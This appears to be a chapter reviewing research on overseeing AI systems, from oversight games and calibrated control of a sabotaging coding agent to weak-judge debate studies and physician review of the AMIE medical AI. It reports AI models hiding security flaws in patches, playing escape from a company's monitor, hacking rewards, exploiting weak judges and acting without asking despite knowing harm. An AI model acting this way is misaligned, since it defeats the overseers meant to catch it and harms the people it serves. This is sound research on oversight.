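Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extended the problem to a long series of decisions in which asking the human carries a penalty. At each step the AI proposes an action and chooses to *play* (act on its own) or *ask*. At the same moment the human chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and she oversees. They chose this rule to represent situations in which forced intervention is impossible or too expensive, so safety depends on the AI's willingness to ask.

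Their main theorem gives conditions under which the AI's preference for acting alone is harmless to the human:

- The interaction is a *Markov potential game*. This means that a single shared quantity, the potential, tracks what either party gains or loses by changing its own behaviour.
- The human gets no separate benefit from being asked. Overman and Bayati call this the *ask-burden* assumption.

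If both conditions hold, and the AI gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation, the human cannot lose by the switch.

The simplest way to meet the conditions is to give the AI and the human the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. The theorem is then almost trivial, because whatever benefits one benefits the other. A second theorem shows that the way of behaving that uses the least oversight while never leading to an unsafe action is stable. Neither party can reduce asking or oversight further without giving up safety. However, the designer has to specify which actions are unsafe in every situation, and in the clot drug example the technician does not know this.

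The guarantee weakens if the two rewards differ. If each differs from a common reward by at most κ per step, the human may lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the AI stops asking, where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the current one. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 40 units, compared with a penalty of 50 for a single unsafe action in the experiment described next.

Overman and Bayati also analysed a version in which the human can only shut the system down. For this version, they also had to assume that the human values the outcome of the proposed action at least as much as the AI does. This excludes the most worrying case, in which the AI values the outcome more than the human would if she understood the action.

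In their first experiment, an AI learned an efficient route through a simulated grid, and the researchers then put lava across that route. The human could recognise lava but did not know the way to the goal, so when she intervened she picked a random action that avoided immediate danger. After training, the AI asked the human near the lava and she oversaw it there, and violations fell from about 15% to zero. An overseer who can recognise dangerous actions can therefore be useful even if she does not know the best one.

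The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant operates tools such as e-mail and smart locks, with a second copy of the same language model playing the human overseer. After training, the AI asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer intervened at similar rates. Overman and Bayati had built the scenarios so that asking and overseeing together always led to a safe next step. The experiment tested whether the AI and the overseer could learn when to consult, not whether the overseer's judgement was good.

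*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) reintroduces a weak overseer. In one example, a warehouse robot wants to take an item from a high shelf, and its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way. The operator cannot see this, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the grab is hazardous, worth −840 to her, and a 70% chance that it is safe, worth +430. The average is +49, so she would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot goes ahead without asking, despite sensor data showing that the action is harmful. In this model, the robot cannot simply cancel the action.

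If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator knows to stop the grab whenever it asks. On average, this gains 96 units over never asking, after deducting for the questions. At the polar station, the technician could treat a rare request from the assistant as an alarm and act on it without understanding the diagnosis. If the assistant asked her to confirm every dose, its requests would no longer signal a problem. An assistant with bad goals could also stay silent when there was one.

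### Calibrated Collective Oversight

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, took a different approach. Their method, *Calibrated Collective Oversight*, does not need any weak overseer to approve or refuse an action. It uses their scores to measure how far the action departs from a safe default, and it uses observed harm to decide how much that departure should count. Each decision has four steps:

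1. The AI lists some possible actions and gives each a score, U, for how useful it expects the action to be. The list always includes a holding action, such as doing nothing or deferring.
2. Several weak scorers, which may be smaller AI models or simple rules, rate every action. The penalty, Δ, is the sum over all scorers of the difference between their rating of the action and their rating of the holding action.
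3. The system carries out the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where λ (lambda) sets how cautious it is. The holding action has no penalty and wins ties.
4. The system observes the loss, from 0 for no harm to 1 for a full violation, and adds η × (loss − α) to λ. Here α is the target rate of violations and η is the step size.

Suppose three scorers rate the holding action 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and a bolder action 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8. The bolder action's penalty is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.7. If the bolder action's usefulness is 0.9 and the holding action's is 0.3, the system takes the bolder action when λ is below about 0.857.

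In this example, λ starts at 0.8, the step size is 0.1 and the target violation rate is 5%. The system takes the bolder action, which turns out to be a violation. λ rises by 0.1 × 0.95 to 0.895, so next time the system takes the holding action. Each safe step lowers λ by 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005, so 19 safe steps offset one violation, which gives the target rate of one violation in twenty steps. But after only eight safe steps, λ is 0.855 and the system would take the same bolder action again. The controller keeps the overall rate of violations near the target, but it doesn't learn that this action is harmful.

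Overman and Bayati prove that after t + 1 decisions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1)

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ and λ̄ is a value high enough for the holding action always to win. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. But it needs the holding action to be harmless, and it needs the scorers to rate every other action at least slightly differently from it. If a harmful action looks exactly like the holding action to all of them, its penalty is zero and no value of λ can block it.

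The researchers tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each problem, and in about half the cases the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated each patch in ten calls, seeing only four random files from the project. With a target of 5%, the system accepted flawed patches on 5.0% of problems, compared with 55% when it always took the most thorough patch. On MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with labelled ethical violations, the violation rate also stayed fairly close to the target, and in one game a 15% target did not reduce reward.

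The controller becomes more cautious until violations fall to the target, however crude the weak scorers' ratings are, so the scorers' contribution is better measured by how much useful work the system still does. With the 5% target, the system solved 14.3% of the software problems, compared with 12% when it always used the minimal patch and 29% when it always used the most thorough one. Using the thorough patch on a random one in eleven problems, and the minimal patch on the rest, would also give a 5% violation rate and would solve about 13.5%. The scorers' advantage over this random method is therefore two or three problems out of 300. However, the random method would require knowing the rate of sabotage in advance, and the controller does not.

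### If the harm is reported late or never

In both tests, the controller learned immediately whether each action was a violation, but a remote reviewer would report this hours or days later. If every report arrives within D decisions, the bound on the average loss grows by D/(t + 1), so the delay adds at most D violations over the life of the system. This matches the exposure in the low-stakes calculation when each decision can do at most one unit of damage.

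In the earlier example of 200 decisions a day and a three-day delay, D is 600. The delay can add ten percentage points to the average after a month, and one point after 300 days. An operator can reduce the early risk by starting with a high λ, so that the system takes holding actions until the first reports come back.

Missing reports are more serious, because the proof requires every loss to arrive eventually. If reviewers notice only half of the violations and the system records the rest as safe, a 5% target allows a true rate of about 10%. If no reports arrive and the system treats this as evidence of safety, λ falls at every step until the weak scorers have no influence. Leaving λ unchanged when no reports arrive avoids this drift, but then nothing corrects a value that was too low from the start. Random errors in the reports matter less because they tend to cancel out, but a consistent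 bias remains however long the system runs.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. A 5% target would not protect an individual patient with a torn aorta. The method also assumes that the holding action is harmless, but at the polar station, waiting damages the cook's heart. If the system counted that damage as a loss above the target, λ would rise with every report, and the controller would choose the holding action again.

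## Experiments on weak judges of strong AI

The earlier example of a poor veto assumed that the overseer lets through 90% of good actions and 40% of bad ones. Researchers can measure such rates by asking a judge to assess a more capable AI's work on problems whose answers the researchers already know. The judge may be a weaker AI or a person without the relevant training.

### Weaker AI models as judges

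An organisation could leave a small, trusted AI model on site to watch the capable one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well this works as the gap in ability grows. They expressed ability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. A player rated d points below an opponent wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A player who is 100 points behind therefore wins 36% of the time, and one who is 400 points behind wins 9% of the time. As a measure of general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then had models play four games in which a *Guard* tries to oversee a *Houdini*, which tries to evade it:

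- *Mafia*: One player is secretly the Mafia and eliminates the others one by one. The five villagers, who are the Guards, discuss who it might be and vote someone out.
- *Debate*: Two models argue for opposite answers to a question. The Guard reads the transcript and picks an answer.
- *Backdoor code*: The Houdini hides a flaw in a program that must still pass its ordinary tests. The Guard inspects the code.
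- *Wargames*: The Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates five simulated months and decides whether the AI escaped.

Each model received two further ratings in each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. The researchers fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability.

They used the lines to estimate the success of *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Each of four 100-point steps is easier than a single 400-point jump, but all four have to succeed. If each has an 80% chance of success, the chain has a 41% chance. The table gives the estimates for a 400-point gap, using the best number of steps for each game.

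| Game | Estimated success of oversight | Success of a Guard that acts at random |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Almost never |
| Debate | 51.7% | 50% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% | Almost never |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Almost never |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge guessing at random would do almost as well. All four figures were calculated from the fitted lines, since nobody ran the chains of oversight. They fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

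Engels and colleagues were encouraged that more capable judges did better in debate while more capable debaters did not. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the difficulty of the questions stayed the same throughout. The better judges may simply have known more of the answers. In backdoor code, stronger Houdinis won more often, but only because more of their flaws worked. The Guard was no more likely to miss a working flaw from a stronger model.

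The games simplify oversight. The models deceived because a prompt told them to, and the hidden flaws were often obvious to humans. Role-playing an escape is also very different from escaping. No Guard could hold an action and ask an expert, so the results cover only immediate oversight.

A single successful check is also not enough if the checks have to continue. According to a formula from Engels and colleagues, if each round of oversight carries a 1% risk of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control falls to half after about 69 rounds.

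Newer models have not made AI judges reliable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, and several other models judged each question before and after reading the debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this could have been chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The models probably knew many of the facts already, which left little for a debate to add. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied AI judges that see the problem, the proposed answer and a critic's argument. According to Carro and colleagues, it found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from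 wrong ones.

Adding more judges did not reliably help either. When copies of one model discussed a case, those in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and they gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Discussion did raise the accuracy of panels of seven varied judges from 58% to 64%. Carro and colleagues varied both the underlying models and the personal backgrounds they told the judges to adopt, so it is unclear which of these helped.

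### Debate and consultancy with human judges

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than they have. They hoped lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question the AI. Experimenters assign the AI the wrong answer half the time. In *open consultancy*, the AI chooses which answer to argue for.

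The technician at the polar station is in a consultancy whenever she decides whether to accept the assistant's diagnosis. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes this as the usual position of people who use AI models. It also cites Michael and colleagues (2023), who found that many judges in consultancy went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

Early results on debate were mixed, according to the reviews by Carro and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debate beat consultancy in experiments where the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when debaters lacked that advantage, AI judges did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly. Khan and colleagues found that judges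 agreed more with stronger consultants, so the judges' accuracy fell.

Later experiments tested judges who already had an opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, both before and after three rounds with either two AI debaters or one consultant. There were 448 sessions of each kind. Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy left it at about 60%.

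In the consultancy sessions, a single consultant often changed the judge's mind. In 140 of them, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of these judges were still right at the end. When the judge began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 75% changed their minds.

The session counts also give the rates for the veto calculation. Judges ended up on the consultant's side in about 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. In the earlier example, where 80% of the AI's actions are good, a veto with these rates raises the average value only from 4 to 4.2. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, it lowers the average from 9.4 to about 8. These judges already knew something about the subject, since they were right about 61% of the time before hearing the consultant. They might treat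 a more reliable adviser differently, because this one was wrong half the time.

Carro and colleagues also tested people, using the same debates about science and technology. They divided 507 participants among five conditions, and each participant judged one case. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, which is eight points above chance, while accuracy after consultancy was about 50%. Part of the gain from debate may come from the low starting point, because people who changed their answers at random would also have moved from 41% towards 50%.

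Their confidence was more useful. Across the debate and group discussion conditions, 61% of judgements made after the debate were correct, compared with 75% of those in which the participant reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. An on-site overseer could rule on the cases she feels sure about and send the rest to the remote reviewer, but in this sample she would have sent on 72% of the cases and been wrong in a quarter of those she kept. The rule would be even less safe with a lone adviser, since Carro and colleagues found that consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate.

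Combining several people's judgements helped somewhat. With each person's vote weighted by confidence, groups were right 65% of the time after a debate. Discussion after the debate did not significantly improve accuracy. A station could poll its crew this way after two AI systems had argued opposite sides of a question.

### An adviser that is usually right

Consultants in these experiments were wrong half the time, whereas an AI that a hospital would consider deploying would usually be right. Recchia and colleagues came closer to this situation by telling participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Its first answers were right for 75% of the questions, which covered medicine, law and the constructed language Lojban, so anyone who accepted them all would have scored 75%.

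In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, then talked to the model and could revise their answers. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% afterwards, but they would have been more accurate if they had simply accepted the model's answers. Half of them had also read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference overall, but it helped when the model's first answer was wrong.

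In 72 cases, people gave the right answer although the model's first answer had been wrong. In 40 of these, they had drawn out contradictions, combined information from several questions, or both. In another 20, the model had simply switched to the right answer and argued for it. Contradictions would not expose an AI that is consistently wrong or that deceives competently.

The second study gave judges much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read an AI's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same AI. Both groups were right about 74% of the time, and so were ten people who did the research without any AI. Two of those ten scored higher than all 106 who saw the AI's answers.

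Doing their own research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what a person already believes. A participant who found support for one part of the AI's explanation may have taken it as support for the conclusion. Bonuses for correct answers did not remove the effect.

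This could also affect a remote reviewer. If the doctors read the assistant's diagnosis before looking at the cook's tracing, they may spend their six hours confirming it. The station could reduce this risk by sending the tracing and the technician's observations first, and the diagnosis only after the doctors have formed their own view. Recchia and colleagues list delaying the machine's prediction among the remedies that other researchers have proposed, but they did not test it.

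Their results also cast doubt on an earlier success, the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. They suspect that people often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works only while people know things the model does not. The technician has one lasting advantage of this kind because she can see the patient.

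Researchers found in 2024 that training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing, which makes the judge's task harder. Later work trained models through debate instead, and Carro and colleagues summarise two results from 2026. Wells and colleagues improved mathematical reasoning by having a weaker AI judge the debates, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less *reward hacking* than a standard method based on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

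### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use either one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, chose a level of care from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

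The language models named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right level of care 56% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 45% of the time. The comparison group did significantly better than the people using models at naming conditions and about equally well at choosing care. All groups tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

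Information was lost at two points in the conversations. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person added symptoms later. People also had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions, only about a third of which were correct.

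The AI's advice could be inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly advised to seek emergency care. A layperson who saw only one of these answers would have had little reason to doubt it.

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results did not predict how real people would do with the same scenario. This is a reason to be cautious about the second experiment in *The Oversight Game*, where a language model played the human overseer.

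The participants read about an imaginary illness, so they could not examine a patient and faced no emergency. They used models from 2024, and newer ones know more medicine and may ask better questions. But the 2024 models already knew most of the relevant conditions, and more medical knowledge would not necessarily solve the problem if people still left out the decisive symptom.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

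Medical training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
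|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The researchers used no real AI and chose an unusually high error rate, so these figures do not predict how often radiologists make mistakes in practice. But they show how a run of good advice can affect experts. A remote reviewer who usually finds the assistant right may also become less likely to notice when it is wrong.

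Teaching doctors about AI did not prevent the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions available to one randomly chosen group. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, this group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted the AI, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger than the overall comparison suggests.

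Asking an AI to explain its answers may not help. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. The technician at the polar station would therefore be most likely to defer on the clot drug, where a mistake could be fatal.

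Clinicians can also fail to benefit from advice that is mostly good. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. Physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

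### When the AI checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, the roles are reversed. The clinician makes the decisions, and a tool called AI Consult reads the notes during the visit and alerts the clinician to possible errors. OpenAI, which took part in the project, reports that in a study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

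A later trial tested whether this improved patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, to work with or without an AI tool of this kind. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were an estimated 23% lower with the AI, but the uncertainty range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The clinical officers with the AI did write better notes and record more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

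Clinicians responded to the tool's most serious alerts quite differently from what automation bias would predict. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The clinicians followed the advice completely in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in 284 cases.

The clinical officers often resisted good advice, unlike the radiologists, who often accepted bad advice. One possible reason is that the radiologists saw the AI's suggestion while still making up their minds, whereas the clinical officers had already written something down when the alert flagged it as wrong. The clinical officers may also have known things about the patient that were not in the notes, but the panel's verdict suggests that this was not usually why they resisted.

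The Penda tool is useful evidence that an AI can support a decision as it is being made without taking it over. But clinical officers are far better able than the technician to choose a treatment for the AI to check. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment, so it did not cover a case like the cook's.

### What the on-site overseer can still do

These experiments give little reason to let the technician release the clot drug whenever she finds the AI's reasoning persuasive. She could still do useful work that does not require her to follow that reasoning. The table lists some of this work and shows how far the experiments tested it.

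| Task | Tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether the AI's answer is right | Yes | People in the studies by Recchia and colleagues did no better than if they had accepted every answer |
| Noticing that the AI contradicts itself | In part | Some people caught errors this way, but a consistently wrong AI would escape notice |
| Recognising when to ask for help | In part | Confident judgements were more often right in the debates run by Carro and colleagues |
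| Reporting observations | In part | About half of the first messages that Bean and colleagues examined left out necessary information |
| Checking the patient's identity and the dose against a list | No | |
| Noticing visible deterioration | No | |

The participants in the study by Bean and colleagues had all the facts in writing, but they had to decide for themselves which were worth mentioning, and they left some out. Doctors avoid this problem by interviewing patients, and an assistant could do the same by asking the technician a fixed series of questions. It might ask whether the pain spreads to the back and whether blood pressure differs between the arms. A torn aorta can cause both signs, but the technician could report them without knowing that.

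A technician can check the drug's name, the dose and the patient's allergies against a list without judging the diagnosis. The doctors should write the list in advance so that the check is independent. If the assistant writes both the order and the list, they will match even when both are wrong.

Noticing deterioration is harder to separate from judgement. Anyone can see that the cook has collapsed, but a technician who has accepted the diagnosis of a heart attack may take a new symptom as further evidence for it. The public tended to underestimate how serious a case was, which is another reason not to rely on her general impression. The doctors could instead give her specific signs to watch for, such as a blood pressure below a stated number or new weakness in one leg, and tell her to stop the drug if any appears.

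## A trial of delayed physician review of a medical AI

If doctors overseas are to decide whether the cook gets the clot drug, their decision should be better than the AI's own. In July 2025 Google researchers tested a similar arrangement with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), an AI system that interviews patients by text. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a restricted version, guardrailed AMIE, which takes the patient's history but may not give individual medical advice. It passes a note and a draft message to a primary care physician, who reviews them later and decides what to send. This is close to division (b) at the polar station, where no action goes ahead until the remote reviewer releases it.

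### How the system withholds advice

The researchers defined individual advice as a diagnosis fitted to the patient, or a recommendation of tests, treatment, referral or other steps fitted to the patient's needs. Three agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model, divide the work:

- The *dialogue agent* collects the history and forms a provisional list of diagnoses, then asks questions to tell them apart. At the end it summarises what it has heard, invites corrections and explains that a physician will see the transcript.
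- The *guardrail agent* checks each reply before the patient sees it. If it finds advice, it rewrites the reply, with at most three attempts per turn.
- The *note-writing agent* first sets down what the patient reported and any measurements, then works out a diagnosis and a plan from them. Last, it drafts a message to the patient in plain language.

The guardrail agent has to apply a rule that people interpret differently. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations and agreed with one another about 80% of the time. The agent matched the final labels about 96% of the time. Those labels came from the two students who agreed with each other most often.

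The physician works on a review screen that Google designed with ten doctors. It shows the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. The physician can edit the note and the message before either sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation. Physicians interviewed after the trial wanted more choices, such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or calling an ambulance.

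Read literally, the rule would also stop the AI from telling a man with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, because that is a recommendation specific to his case. A service that accepted such patients would need a standing order for emergencies.

### The trial and its main results

The trial used 60 invented cases. Half involved conditions that British guidance expects physician assistants to manage independently, and half involved conditions it does not expect them to manage. Actors played the patients, and each performed the same case three times, once with AMIE, once with a primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians worked under the same ban on advice as AMIE and wrote the same kind of note and message. The trial recruited 20 physicians with at most five years' experience, and 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

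Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, acted as overseers. They were not told who had conducted each interview, although they may have been able to tell from AMIE's much longer notes. The researchers asked them to act as if they were responsible for the outcome. A further 19 physicians, who had the correct answers, rated the notes before and after the overseers' edits.

| Measure | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
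|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Warning-sign questions covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overseer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The lapses in AMIE's consultations were mild. Raters judged that none of its consultations definitely contained advice, compared with 15% of the physicians'. Physicians normally give advice during consultations, and nobody had trained them to withhold it, so the comparison probably makes them look worse than they are in practice. The figures for correct diagnoses come from an automated grader that, like AMIE, ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the human raters also preferred AMIE's diagnoses.

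Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text. The trial did not measure this difference directly, because the consultation times came from an earlier AMIE study. Overseers spent slightly longer on AMIE's notes than on the human clinicians' notes.

### What the physicians' edits did

The overseers saw a clinically significant reason to edit the treatment plan in half of the AMIE cases. But their edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnosis in only 4 of 60 cases, lowered it in 13 and left it unchanged in 43. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would occur about 5% of the time.

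Edits to the human clinicians' work did more good, improving the diagnosis in 20% of the physicians' cases and about 17% of those handled by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Part of the difference may be *regression to the mean*. Ratings vary somewhat by chance, so a set of notes that scores very high at first tends to score lower when rated again, and a low-scoring set tends to score higher. AMIE's diagnoses also left less room for improvement, since its top diagnosis was wrong in only 11 of the 60 cases.

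Many of the overseers' edits shortened AMIE's notes, for example by deleting its reasons for each possible diagnosis. A busy colleague might welcome the shorter note even if a rater marked it down. Overseers also wrote for other readers, including patients and billing departments, and the raters may not have had those readers in mind.

Overall, the edits do not look good. The raters considered the overseer's final decision appropriate in half of the AMIE cases. In 43.3% they thought the overseer had edited the message badly or should have left it alone, and in 6.7% they had too little information to decide. Edits to the plan tended to make the choice of tests worse and the follow-up arrangements better.

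In the earlier calculation, waiting for a reviewer was worthwhile only if the reviewer made fewer errors than the AI. In this trial, the edits to the diagnoses would have had a negative value even if they had arrived instantly, unless the average improvement mattered more than about three times as much as the average deterioration. That is possible, because the ratings did not measure how much harm each change would prevent or cause. For example, catching one missed emergency could matter more than making several lists of diagnoses slightly less complete.

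### Whether the physicians were the stronger judges

The trial did not measure how well the overseers would have diagnosed the same cases on their own, so it does not show whether they were better judges than AMIE. The less experienced physicians in the control group did much worse than AMIE, though they were working under unfamiliar rules. They were also more confident in their diagnoses and plans than the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but did not receive higher ratings. An overseer who was similarly overconfident would overrule the AI too often.

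In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, then saw an AI's answer and gave a final diagnosis. Their initial diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. When they switched to the AI's answer, they were right 95.9% of the time. In the 104 cases where they overruled it, they were right only 31.7% of the time. Professors of ear medicine did somewhat better, but were still right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they overruled it.

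*AI-Based EMG Reporting*, a randomised trial of reports on electrical tests of nerves and muscles, found the opposite. The AI's own reports scored 0.70 on average, while physicians' reports scored 0.94 with or without its help. The physicians were clearly better judges than the AI, and they brought its poor drafts up to their usual standard.

More recent comparisons of conversational systems also reached different results. In May 2026, *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) reported that physicians equalled or beat an AI in every area of simulated telehealth visits. Physicians scored 84% for their lists of possible diagnoses, and the AI scored 73%. Three months later, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) reported that, in a pilot using simulated video calls, a newer version of AMIE scored 97.5% for reasoning and diagnosis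 and physicians scored 76.2%. An automated grader produced the second set of scores, and the two studies used different cases. A hospital would therefore need to compare its own reviewers with its own AI on the kind of decision in question before letting the reviewers rewrite the AI's conclusions.

In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians made plans for 200 cases, then revised them after reading an AI's recommendations. The plans followed medical guidelines 50.5% of the time before revision and 70.0% after. The physicians did not simply copy the AI, and one rejected its proposal to give a thyroid drug before a confirmatory test. Only 4% of the revised plans gained an inappropriate test or treatment. But these figures measure how an AI changes physicians' plans, so they don't settle the doubt about Google's trial,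 which concerns what physicians add to an AI's work.

### What review adds besides accuracy

A physician who approves a message takes responsibility for it. Giving individual diagnoses and treatment plans is regulated, so a licensed professional has to remain accountable even if the AI is usually right. This was Google's main reason for the system's design.

The researchers found that overseers also consistently corrected invented or misremembered details in the notes. They could do so by comparing each note with the transcript, which takes much less judgement than choosing between diagnoses. About 12.5% of AMIE's notes contained such errors, compared with 21% of the physicians' and 14.3% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In one case AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

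Overseers also often added recommendations for more urgent care, which AMIE and both groups of human clinicians sometimes left out when a patient needed it. A delay makes this kind of correction less valuable.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-written reports on 24 cases and judged them about as good as their own. The reports saved no review time, because the physicians still had to verify everything they would be responsible for. Physicians in Google's trial also found editing mentally demanding, partly because AMIE wrote at such length.

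Reviewers could therefore follow different rules for facts, urgency and diagnosis. They could freely correct facts against the transcript and raise the level of care. Before replacing the AI's main diagnosis, they might have to name the evidence it had overlooked or ask a second physician. Nobody has tested these rules, but they would keep the kinds of edit that seemed most useful in the trial and limit the kind that more often did harm.

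### A delay without consequences

Vedadi and colleagues separated the review from the interview so that physicians could do it whenever they had time. They did not vary how long the patient waited or attach any penalty to the wait. The patients were actors whose conditions did not worsen, so every message still fit the patient when it arrived. The trial therefore tested expert approval after the interview, but did not measure how much a delay of six hours or two days would matter.

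The trial had other limits. All consultations were by text, so nobody could examine the patient, and the cases had known answers. Some cases called for more urgent care, but the trial did not measure how waiting for review would affect such patients. The model dates from early 2025, and newer ones may diagnose better, which would leave reviewers even less to improve. All the researchers worked for Google, whose parent company paid for the study.

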